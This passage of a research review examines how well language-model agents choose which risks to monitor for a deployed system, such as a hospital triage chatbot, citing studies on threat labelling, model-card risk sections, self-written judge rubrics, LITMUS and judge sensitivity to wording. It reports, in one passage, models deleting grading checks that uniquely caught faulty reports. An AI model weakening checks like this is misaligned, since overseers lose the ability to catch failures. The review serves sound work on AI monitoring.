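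In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested how well five models label threats. They gave each model six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each threat. STRIDE is a standard scheme with six categories: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions per prompt type. Average accuracy was 63% with a plain prompt and 71% with worked examples and internet search. Part of the improvement came from an example that closely resembled one of the test threats and had the same labels.

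The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far stronger, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's tools. The type of error is more informative. For eavesdropping on one of the network's internal links, the models almost always chose information disclosure alone. The reference labels also included spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper can use what they learn for both. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy call these second-order threats. The task was labelling, but it resembles the scoping step in one respect: the models had to pick every applicable category from a fixed list. A scoping agent for the triage chatbot could make the same mistake by selecting leaks of patient data but omitting impersonation of patients, which leaked data makes easier.

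### What people leave out

A tool that misses 17 of 63 flaws may still do better than the alternative, a list written by a person. A fair comparison would give people and models the same description and score both against an independent key. Adamov and colleagues compared two tools and had no human group. Mollaeefar and colleagues collected human lists but used them as the standard, so their scores don't measure what the people missed.

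We have better evidence about which risks people write down when nobody tests them. Developers who share a model on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, can describe it in a model card, which can include a section on risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,181 model cards from July 2024. Only 64,116 of them, or 14%, had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template text unchanged. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, that described any risk in substance. The share of cards with a risk section was higher in 2022, at 17%.

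The researchers then compared the 37,401 risk mentions in these cards, the 967 risks the MIT repository had collected from other frameworks, and 869 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. The table gives the share of each source that falls into four of the seven categories.

| Risk category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
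|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of mentions and 24% of incidents). They wrote much less about how people might misuse the model, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of recorded incidents.

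These figures are shares of attention and can't be converted into recall. The incident column is also biased, because slow or diffuse harms seldom make the news. GPT-4o sorted the developers' mentions and the incidents into categories. When tried on the MIT entries, the same method agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements concerned malicious use and misinformation, which overlap with other categories. Such errors can't easily explain the gap between 4% and 22%, but the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

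The model cards are a weak human baseline. The developers who write them often don't know how others will use the model, and many evidently didn't want to fill in the section. A specialist hired by a hospital to assess its chatbot would do better. But many organisations have no such specialist, and their realistic alternative to an AI-drafted scope may be a hurried list or none at all. If a scoping agent relies on a use-case description written by the same developers, the description will cover the intended use, and the agent may get no hint that a fraudster could want to use the system for something else.

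### Whose list is the answer key?

Tirupathi and colleagues compared three industry studies of AI in software development, so one human-written list of risks can be scored against another. In their summary, McKinsey lists seven risks, the Mindforge consortium nine, and UK Finance with Accenture seven, for a total of ten different risks. If Mindforge's list is the answer key, McKinsey's has a recall of 7/9, or 78%, and UK Finance's 6/9, or 67%. If McKinsey's is the key, Mindforge's scores 100% and UK Finance's 86%, because UK Finance has no separate entry for malicious use. Measured against all ten risks, McKinsey and UK Finance each score 70%.

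The studies were written for different readers and didn't aim to be complete, so a missing entry isn't necessarily an oversight. Still, the comparison suggests that a scoping agent with 75% recall against one of these lists would be doing about as well as the other professional teams, and that its score could rise or fall by 20 points or more if the tester chose another list.

Gaps in the answer key also distort precision. *RiskRAG* (2025) presents a tool that suggests risks for an AI model by looking at similar models, and evaluates it using existing model cards as "pseudo ground truth". The card for Google's text-generation model flan-t5-large listed biased training data and harmful or explicit content. The tool added hallucination, misinformation, unsupported languages and malicious use, among others. These are all reasonable, but each counts as a false positive because it isn't on the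 card. *RiskRAG* therefore gives precision less weight than recall, although recall is also easy to achieve against a card with two entries.

Some disagreements are matters of judgment that no amount of extra work on the answer key would resolve. In one of the 5G threats, an attacker impersonates a network component. Every model labelled this as spoofing, which sounds right, but the answer counted as wrong because the reference labels took the phone user's viewpoint and listed only information disclosure. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their labels may not be the only valid ones. When three experts checked a sample of the evidence behind *LITMUS*, pairs of them agreed on average only 67% of the time about whether a passage was relevant to the risk.

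Planted flaws avoid part of this problem. Nobody has to debate whether a flaw in VulnBank is real, because people can exploit it. Adamov and colleagues argue that this makes it possible to test whether a tool covered weaknesses that are actually present, rather than whether it matched one expert's report. An analyst still has to judge the matches, and the application may have unintended flaws that aren't on the list. The method also suits some risks better than others. A programmer can build an application that leaks passwords, but it is much harder to build one in which patients are known to rely too heavily on a chatbot's advice.

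As in GAF-Guard's evaluation, a risk that both the model and the experts who wrote the key overlook doesn't lower the score. Some overlap in what they miss is likely, because language models learn largely from what people have written. Tuning a scoping agent to a key that omits relevant risks can even make its scope worse. Suppose ten risks are relevant to the triage chatbot, six of them obvious and four obscure, and the key contains only the six obvious ones. A scoping agent selects those six and one of the obscure ones. Its measured recall is 6/6, or 100%, while its true recall is 7/10. Its measured precision is 6/7, because the test counts the obscure risk as a mistake. If developers then adjust the agent to improve its score on this test, the only change that would help is to stop it selecting the obscure risk, which would lower its true recall to 6/10.

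## Do models fail to think of the right criteria, or fail to choose them?

Comparing a model's finished list of risks with an answer key shows how many risks are missing but not why. The model may never have thought of a missing risk, or it may have thought of it and left it out. In the first case it needs more information or a better search, and in the second it needs a better way of choosing which risks to include.

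Research on LLM-as-judge systems can help separate failures to think of the right criteria from failures to choose them. Many of these systems first write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an answer, and then check the answer against it. Like a scoping agent, the model has to decide in advance what to look for, and an omission has a similar effect. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model-written rubric covers only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

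### Self-written and human-written rubrics

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which was better. They took the pairs from existing datasets and kept the hard ones, such as those where the worse answer was much longer or more neatly formatted. Annotators then wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Two people worked on each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged their versions.

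Each judge model chose the better of two answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric that a model had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often its choice matched the human verdict. Without a rubric, two models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because Zhang and colleagues had selected pairs that tend to mislead judges.

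| Judge model | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics beat self-written ones by 22 to 28 points, with a median of about 27. Both conditions used the same judge model and grading procedure, so the difference must come from the criteria. Even with human rubrics, the judges got at least about 15% of pairs wrong. In some of these cases, the model identified that an answer failed an essential criterion but still preferred it.

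Zhang and colleagues also measured *rubric recall*, the share of human-written criteria that also appear in the model's rubric. It is the closest counterpart to scope recall. Across five methods, it ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria written by people, had the highest recall, and OpenRubric was next at 47.5%. Both methods produced about 15 criteria per task, while most human rubrics had four to six. About 70% of the criteria these two methods produced matched nothing in the human rubric.

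These recall figures are low partly because the matching was strict. A language model accepted a match only if essentially the same answers would meet both criteria, so a broader version of a human criterion counted as a miss. On a sample of 200 criteria, human annotators agreed with the model's decisions 79% of the time. The 27-point gap in accuracy doesn't depend on this matching, so it is the more reliable result.

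More computation didn't close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Further rounds of revision changed each model's accuracy by at most one point. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric. Zhang and colleagues conclude that extra samples mostly add noise rather than the missing criteria. However, they measured accuracy here, not recall, so the larger samples may have included some of the missing criteria along with poor ones that outweighed them.

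Models can nearly close the gap by using criteria drawn from comparisons of earlier answers. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model compare better and worse answers from a dataset of 36,591 pairs and name the criteria that separated them. This produced a bank of about a thousand criteria. A small trained selector then picked six for each new task, using only the instruction. With these, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, against 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones. The judge could evidently use good criteria once it had them, and the bank supplied information about what had gone wrong in earlier answers.

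The learned and human rubrics led to different results on 27% of the pairs. Each was right on about half of those, so their overall accuracy was similar. Low recall against one person's rubric can therefore understate how useful another rubric is.

### Requirements that nobody states

Many of the missing criteria were implicit in the instruction. One user asked for Java code to translate database queries from one query language to another and "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. To satisfy the human rubric, an answer had to admit this and say which cases it covered. The model's rubric had checks for particular libraries and coding patterns, and it led the judge to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything.

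Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric favoured an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the winning answer was one that assumed a rate of 3%.

The largest losses were in safety, where judges were right on only 25% to 39% of pairs with self-written rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. Many of these requests should have been refused, but a refusal fails a rubric made up of what the user asked for. Sun and colleagues' learned criteria also fell furthest short of the human ones in safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

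A use-case description can mislead a scoping agent in the same way because it covers what the application is supposed to do. A hospital that describes its triage chatbot as a tool for assessing symptoms is unlikely to mention patients who give too little information for an assessment. A confident answer to such a patient could be dangerous, just as the assumed interest rate was misleading.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found a related weakness in rubrics for medical answers. In one case, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' rubric had 14 criteria, which included working with the post's staff to arrange transport, explaining what to do if the umbilical cord came out first, and a penalty for suggesting manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform on herself. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model,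 wrote ten criteria, such as recommending transfer to a better-equipped facility and not playing down the urgency. These are sensible, but most would apply to almost any obstetric emergency.

Dhole and Agichtein then gave the model human-written rubrics for similar questions as examples. The share of human criteria it missed fell from 56% to 41%, though its rubrics also became more repetitive. Both figures depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match, which was set at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.1, the model with examples missed only 2.4%. The improvement from adding examples is more informative than either miss rate, and it suggests that a scoping agent could benefit from seeing the scopes of similar deployments. Those scopes won't help with a risk that they all omit, however.

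### Criteria that a system finds and then discards

RubricBench and RubricRAG score finished rubrics, so a criterion that the model considered and dropped looks the same as one it never considered. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured thinking of criteria and choosing them separately. Their tasks came from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a business deal. One task involved a memo for a procurement committee, based on eight documents about a supplier, including a draft contract and internal emails. The expert rubric for this memo had 73 criteria, including that the summary should state the total contract value of $43.2 million. The system had to work out such criteria from the task and the documents without seeing the expert rubric.

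The system searched for criteria in several ways. One process proposed criteria freely, in four separate runs. Others went through the obligations in contracts, followed people and companies from one document to another, or started from a stated fact and proposed how the memo should reflect it. A final process added details such as amounts and dates to criteria already found. After removing duplicates, the system had a pool of 336 to 478 criteria per task. On four tasks held back from development, the pools covered an average of 87.6% of the expert criteria.

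Nobody wants to grade a memo against 400 criteria, so the system ranked the pool and kept the top *k*. For comparison, Karkehabadi and colleagues reordered the same pool using the expert rubric. At each step, this informed ordering took the criterion that covered the most expert criteria not yet covered. It would be useless in practice, because it needs the answers, but it shows how much a good selection could get out of the pool. The *coverage-selection gap* is the difference between the two:

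*G*(*k*) = Recall@*k*(informed ordering) − Recall@*k*(automatic ranking)

Recall@*k* is the share of expert criteria that the first *k* criteria cover.

| Criteria kept (*k*) | Automatic ranking | Informed ordering | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 | 36.8 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 57.3 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 | 34.5 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 | 15.4 |

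With 60 criteria, about as many as the experts wrote, the informed ordering covered every expert criterion in the pool. The automatic ranking missed 65.1% of the expert criteria. The system never generated 12.4% of the expert criteria, and it generated another 52.7% but ranked them too low, so selection caused about four fifths of the misses.

### Why ranking by recurrence drops rare items

The automatic ranking favours ideas that recur in the pool. A small language model turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The score of a criterion *c* is its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours, *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>5</sub>:

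*s*(*c*) = [cos(*c*, *n*<sub>1</sub>) + … + cos(*c*, *n*<sub>5</sub>)] / 5

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The method isn't unreasonable, since an idea that several searches find may well be relevant. But the score doesn't depend on what the selection already covers.

Suppose the pool for the triage chatbot contains eight wordings of "invents medical facts", six of "reveals patient data" and one of "gives less urgent advice when a relative plays down the symptoms". The eight wordings closely resemble one another and might each score 0.9, while the last criterion has no close neighbours and scores 0.4. A list of eight criteria could then contain only versions of the same risk. A method that selected a criterion unlike the previous ones at each step would cover all three risks with three criteria.

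Selecting criteria with a language model worked worse than ranking them by recurrence. Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model judge each criterion separately, and also had it choose one criterion from each group of similar ones. Both methods threw out useful but unusual criteria. They lowered F1, a score that combines recall and precision, by 0.098 compared with the unfiltered pool, whereas dropping the 30% of criteria with the lowest recurrence scores raised it by 0.066. The language model result may matter more for scoping than the ranking result does, because scoping agents normally choose by a language model's judgment, not by a similarity score.

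The choice of search directions also affected the pool's recall. Adding a search through contract obligations raised recall by 10 points, following people and companies between documents raised it by 9, and starting from stated facts raised it by 6. Generating more criteria in directions already searched added at most 1.5 points, which is consistent with the RubricBench result that sampling more rubrics didn't help.

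The size of the gap is uncertain. There were only four held-out tasks, all from the same field, and the ranker was very simple, so a better one would probably narrow the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol both generated the criteria and matched them to the experts', and no person checked the matches. The matching seems to have been generous, since the first ten criteria in the informed ordering covered nearly three expert criteria each. Any mistaken matches would exaggerate the gap, because the informed ordering selects criteria using those matches.

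A similar problem appeared when models chose which checks to delete from a checklist. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 5.5 models to review and improve checklists for grading security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. Over 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had each been the only check to catch some faulty report, and only 2 had ever helped to fail a correct one. People who narrowed the SigmaHQ rules were usually reacting to false alarms, but these models mostly deleted checks that had caused none.

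One set of checklists included an open-ended question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus 5.5 deleted this check from nearly every checklist and called it "vague" in one of its notes. Before the revisions, the checklists had caught all 12 reports that left out a weakness nobody had planned for. Afterwards they caught 3 in one run and 1 in another. The models can't have failed to think of this check, because it was already in the checklist they were revising.

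RubricBench suggests that models fail to think of the right criteria, while the due-diligence study suggests that they think of them but choose poorly. Part of this difference comes from the tasks. Most due-diligence criteria concern facts in the documents, so a broad search can find them. Many of the criteria that models missed in RubricBench depended on something that the instruction left out. This suggests that a scoping agent is more likely to drop risks during selection if they have some basis in the system's documents, and may never think of risks that arise from unstated circumstances.

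### When a rubric is worse than none

An incomplete rubric can be worse than no rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. It chose the better answer 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric written from the question alone. When the rubric writer first saw sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Sample answers also helped on a second dataset, but accuracy there (64.7%) was still slightly lower than with no rubric (67.1%).

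Results for models newer than GPT-4o are more mixed. Sun and colleagues tested five judge models on RubricBench and found an average accuracy of 57.4% without rubrics and 57.3% with self-written ones. Self-written rubrics raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy by 8 points and lowered Qwen3.5-397B's by 6.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the harm to how a rubric directs attention. A list of criteria encourages a judge to ignore anything else it might otherwise have responded to, and irrelevant criteria can then decide the verdict. People are vulnerable to this too. In the RubricBench study, two annotators judged 100 pairs and were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

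However, models can also overlook omissions when they have no checklist. When Asgari and colleagues asked for an overall verdict without one, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had omitted a planted finding, and Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. The researchers had not asked the models to check whether the reports were complete.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) argues that current models can't properly judge their own rubrics, and it looks for gaps indirectly. In one step, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric. A separate reviewer model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, then looks for anything a good answer would still need. This works because a gap in a rubric can show up in a single answer. A risk missing from a triage chatbot's monitoring may be harder to expose, since bad advice can look reasonable until someone learns what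 happened to the patient.

### How far the comparison with scopes holds

Scoping most resembles rubric writing when an agent writes its own list of risks from a few sentences of description. For that case, Shen and colleagues' results suggest that the agent should also see sample conversations. A new deployment has no real conversations yet, but a hospital could use messages from a pilot.

The resemblance is weaker when the agent chooses from a fixed taxonomy instead of producing its own list, so a rubric recall of about 50% probably overstates how much it would miss. Taxonomy categories are also broader than most rubric criteria, which makes them easier to match. However, the agent may still select the wrong risks. GAF-Guard keeps every risk that its questionnaire brings up, but under a cap of five, as in some of IBM's examples, an agent could choose familiar risks over a rare but serious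 one.

A taxonomy also can't supply a risk that its writers overlooked. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that, for any fixed and finite set of criteria, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the resulting scores. There are infinitely many possible standards, and a finite list can capture only some of them. The proof is a reason to adapt the list to its use, but it doesn't show that any real deployment comes close to this worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how much a general taxonomy misses.

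The finding that a poor rubric can be worse than none applies least well to risk monitoring. In grading, all the criteria contribute to one verdict, so a bad criterion can overturn a correct judgment. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if an answer must pass ten checks, and each check wrongly fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers will pass. Detectors usually raise separate alerts, so an unnecessary detector for faulty tool calls adds false alarms but doesn't stop the detector for abusive language from firing. Monitoring half the relevant risks should therefore still catch more problems than no monitoring would, unless staff stop reading the alerts or the hospital drops other safeguards because it believes the chatbot is covered.

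Mistakes in a scope last longer than mistakes in a rubric, because a rubric of the kind tested here applies to one question, whereas a scope applies to every conversation until someone revises it. A human reviewer can correct the scope, and has more freedom than the RubricBench annotators, who had to use the model's criteria as they stood. But to add a missing risk, the reviewer has to think of it while reading a list that doesn't mention it.

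## How much does the scope depend on wording, evidence and model?

A scoping agent may list different risks for the same hospital triage chatbot when the hospital describes it in different but equally accurate ways. The list can also change with the phrasing of the question, the documents the agent consults, the examples in its prompt, and the model it runs on. Even when all of these stay the same, the list can vary by chance. *LITMUS* offers the most direct evidence, because it tests whether a system can determine if a particular risk applies to a particular use. Much of the other evidence comes from LLM-as-judge research.

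### How LITMUS decides whether a risk applies

*LITMUS*, from IBM Research, takes a use-case description and one of the 24 risk categories in the MIT taxonomy. It joins them into a single claim, for example that unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's speech-command system. It then checks the claim with FactReasoner, an earlier tool for verifying factual statements, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into smaller ones, each about one part of the use. The car example has two: discrimination is a risk in the voice commands, and it is a risk in the language understanding behind them.
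2. The model rewrites vague references so that each smaller claim makes sense alone.
3. A Google search retrieves web pages about each smaller claim.
4. A probabilistic model combines the evidence from these pages and estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true.

LITMUS accepts the risk only if more than half of the smaller claims have support. In the car example, the search found support for both claims. If it had found support for only one, LITMUS would have rejected the risk.

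The developers tested this on 320 pairs of a use and a risk. For 200 of them, they took real incidents from the AI Incident Database and had a language model describe each system as it might have looked before anything went wrong. For example, the model described Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, as a system that talks with users and learns from them. The right answer for these 200 pairs is that the risk applies. Incident databases don't list risks that are irrelevant to a system, so the developers had ChatGPT invent the other 120 pairs, five for each category. One pairs environmental harm with an offline spell-checker.

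Both halves of the test have weaknesses. The 200 real risks had already caused reported incidents, so the web probably has more about them than about the risks of a new deployment. Some of the invented labels are debatable. One pair treats discrimination as irrelevant to a lender that bases credit decisions only on cash-flow records, although income and spending patterns can differ between social groups.

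### Asking whether something is not a risk

The developers ran the test with two wordings, one claiming that the risk "is a risk" and the other that it "is not a risk". For comparison, they put the same claims directly to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Wording | Relevant risks missed (of 200) | Irrelevant risks accepted (of 120) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
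|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS | "is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 98.0% | 85.6% | 0.914 |
| LITMUS | "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 0.912 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 1 | 32 | 99.5% | 86.1% | 0.923 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 | 100% | 78.4% | 0.879 |

The developers conclude that LITMUS is far more consistent than the plain model and isn't sensitive to how the claim is put. Its F1 score supports them, since it barely moved. (They also give its accuracy under the negative wording as 94%, but their counts give 89%.) Yet the negative wording made LITMUS miss almost six times as many relevant risks. F1 hides this because it treats both kinds of error alike:

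F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of relevant risks accepted, *FP* the number of irrelevant risks accepted, and *FN* the number of relevant risks missed. The positive wording gives 392 / (392 + 33 + 4), and the negative wording gives 354 / (354 + 11 + 23). The negative wording's 19 extra misses and 22 fewer false positives almost cancel out.

In a monitoring scope, missed and irrelevant risks would not be equally harmful. An irrelevant risk adds a detector whose false alerts staff will notice, while a missed risk is left out without any alert. The negative wording reduces total harm only if a missed risk is less than 22/19, or about 1.16, times as harmful as an irrelevant one. If a missed risk is ten times as harmful, the negative wording raises the weighted total from 73 to 241.

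The number of risks accepted also changed more for LITMUS than for the plain model. LITMUS's total fell from 229 to 188 of the 320 pairs as it began to leave risks out, while the plain model's rose from 231 to 255 as it became too inclusive.

The reason for the shift is unclear. LITMUS rejects any claim that lacks support. If rejecting "this is not a risk" counts as accepting the risk, thin evidence should have led to fewer misses under the negative wording, not more. The search may have returned different pages for negative claims, or the language model may have misinterpreted how a page bears on a negative statement. Random day-to-day changes in live search results may also have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain such a large rise in misses alongside such a large fall in false positives.

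Asking a scoping agent whether something is a risk can evidently produce a different scope from asking whether it is *not* a risk. Few people would ask only the second question, but a compliance form might well ask the agent to confirm which categories don't apply.

### When missing evidence counts as safety

LITMUS searches for evidence because a plain model's reasons are hard to check. When the developers examined 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B had given for its verdicts, only a third had the title of a real paper, and fewer than a fifth were correct in every detail. LITMUS links to pages that a reviewer can open, including pages with arguments against the risk.

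LITMUS rejects a risk for lack of evidence just as it does for contrary evidence. FactReasoner has a separate "undecided" verdict for claims whose probability stays near 0.5, but LITMUS changes this to "not a risk". Its developers advise users to treat such cases as gaps in the evidence rather than exclusions. A program that switches on detectors based only on the final verdict would lose that distinction.

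There is much less literature on risks from several AI agents interacting than on discrimination, and LITMUS rejects these multi-agent risks more often, even when they apply. Short descriptions also lead to more rejections because the search finds fewer supporting pages, so a one-sentence description would tend to produce a shorter scope. In threat modelling, however, extra documentation didn't consistently help.

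Evidence can also mislead the system when there is plenty of it. In the case based on Zillow's inaccurate price predictions, LITMUS wrongly rejected lack of capability or robustness as a risk, using evidence from publications about accurate house-price models.

The publications showed that accurate models exist, but a particular company's model could still fail. LITMUS made the same mistake with an exam-grading system when it counted an article about a "robust, scalable solution" for monitoring academic performance as evidence against a robustness risk. Researchers are more likely to publish a model that works than one that doesn't, so this kind of search is probably biased towards rejecting risks about poor performance.

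Loosely related evidence can also add a risk to the scope. For a system that analyses data to manage vehicle fleets, LITMUS accepted exposure to toxic content as a risk, with a probability of 0.98. Its evidence was a source's claim that AI training data scraped from public websites probably contains toxic material. That claim could apply to almost any application built on a language model, so it gives little reason to monitor this system in particular for toxic content.

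A model can treat missing information as a sign of safety even when it hasn't done a search. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a language model sorted 138 uses of AI into risk levels, and human reviewers checked the results. They agreed on 90% of the uses. For the other 14, the reviewers found too little information to assign a level, but the model had rated them all low risk.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety. The models could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. If scoping agents behave similarly, adding a hospital's own incident reports to the description may change the scope less than the hospital expects.

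### One system, several descriptions

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) ran an actual scoping tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, on reworded descriptions. This library selects risks with an LLM-as-judge (Bagehorn and colleagues) and also supplies them to GAF-Guard (Tirupathi and colleagues).

The researchers started with one-line descriptions of three AI uses: a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, a fraud detector that blocks transactions, and an autonomous vehicle. They used GPT-4o to list nine groups of people for each use, such as surgeons who would use the medical assistant and patients it would affect. They added each group to the description and paraphrased the result in six ways, some as slight as a change of punctuation.

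The researchers kept a risk for a group only if it appeared under every paraphrase that returned any risks. For most groups, this rule excluded most of the risks on the combined list for that use. Paraphrasing doesn't explain all of these exclusions, because the combined list also included risks that the tool had proposed only for other groups. But ignoring the paraphrases that returned nothing made the lists look more stable than they were. One group in the fraud case got no risks under any paraphrase, and the researchers dropped it from the results. In a live deployment, the scope for that group would have been empty.

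The table shows how often the groups' lists conflicted, meaning the tool kept a risk for one group but not for another.

| Use | Groups | Risks on the combined list | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |

The low figure for medical diagnosis doesn't prove that the tool was stable there, because a risk that it proposed once and then didn't keep for any group counts as agreement.

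Yadav and colleagues treat the conflicts as useful information about how different people see risk. That may be true when consulting those people, but the conflicts are more of a problem for monitoring, because the same detectors serve both surgeons and patients. An accurate description of the system can mention either group, so someone who writes "surgeons using an AI medical diagnosis assistant" may get a different scope from a colleague who writes about its impact on patients. The study has no reference list of risks, so it can't show which scope would be more complete.

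### Telling chance from framing

To check whether its scope is reliable, a team will probably run the scoping agent several times and compare the results. Repeated runs with identical input reveal random variation, but they can't reveal a framing effect (a systematic shift caused by the wording) because the wording never changes.

Suppose the hospital describes its chatbot as a tool that helps patients assess symptoms, and the agent then selects unsafe medication advice in 60% of runs but never selects failure to respond to suicidal users. Five runs will give differing results on medication advice 91% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵), so the team will probably notice the inconsistency. But every run will omit the suicide risk, no matter how many the team does, and more runs would only make the team more confident in leaving it out. If the description mentioned that some patients are in distress,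 the agent might select that risk every time. The repeated runs in GAF-Guard's evaluation have the same limitation.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the two kinds of variation separately. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions together with a written safety policy, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. Each judge first saw identical prompts three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. It then saw the policy in rewritten forms that three human annotators had certified as equivalent in meaning. The effect of a rewrite is

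excess flip rate = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed between identical runs

| Judge | Verdicts changed between identical runs | Excess after equivalent rewrites | Excess after moving exceptions to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
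| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

Gemini 3 Flash contradicted itself in only about one in a hundred comparisons, so it would have passed a test based on repetition, but it was the judge most sensitive to rewriting. GPT-5.4-mini looked unreliable when repeated, but rewriting had no statistically significant effect on it overall. Under a second policy, however, rewriting affected GPT-5.4-mini more than any other judge.

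Rewriting the cases changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, no more often than repeating them did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on equivalent rewrites of clear-cut cases, but chance explains these changes at least as well as wording does. Stronger scoping agents may therefore have less trouble with harmless paraphrases, though one model on a few hundred cases is weak evidence.

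Some changes pushed verdicts in one direction. When the policy described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, three of the four smaller judges became more likely to answer "safe". Irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review committee notes, mostly had the opposite effect, perhaps because they made the policy seem stricter. A use-case description that opens with the chatbot's safeguards might likewise lead an agent to select fewer risks.

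Zhang (2026) found larger effects in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using three versions of each of four prompt designs. All twelve prompts defined harm in the same way, yet the judge called anywhere from 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Changing only the version within a design moved the figure by up to 20.1 percentage points. For most of the six models, the third version was the strictest in every design, which is consistent with a framing effect. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which version was right.

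Most of this instability came from copyright, where the judge's average rate changed by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't change at all. People also disagree about when a paraphrase of protected text becomes harmful, so the wording may have mattered most where the definition left room for interpretation. If the same is true when an AI system sets its monitoring scope, obvious risks would stay in the scope while debatable ones would be added or dropped as the wording changes. The percentages don't apply to that decision, because judging an answer is a different task from choosing what to monitor.

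### Other examples, other models

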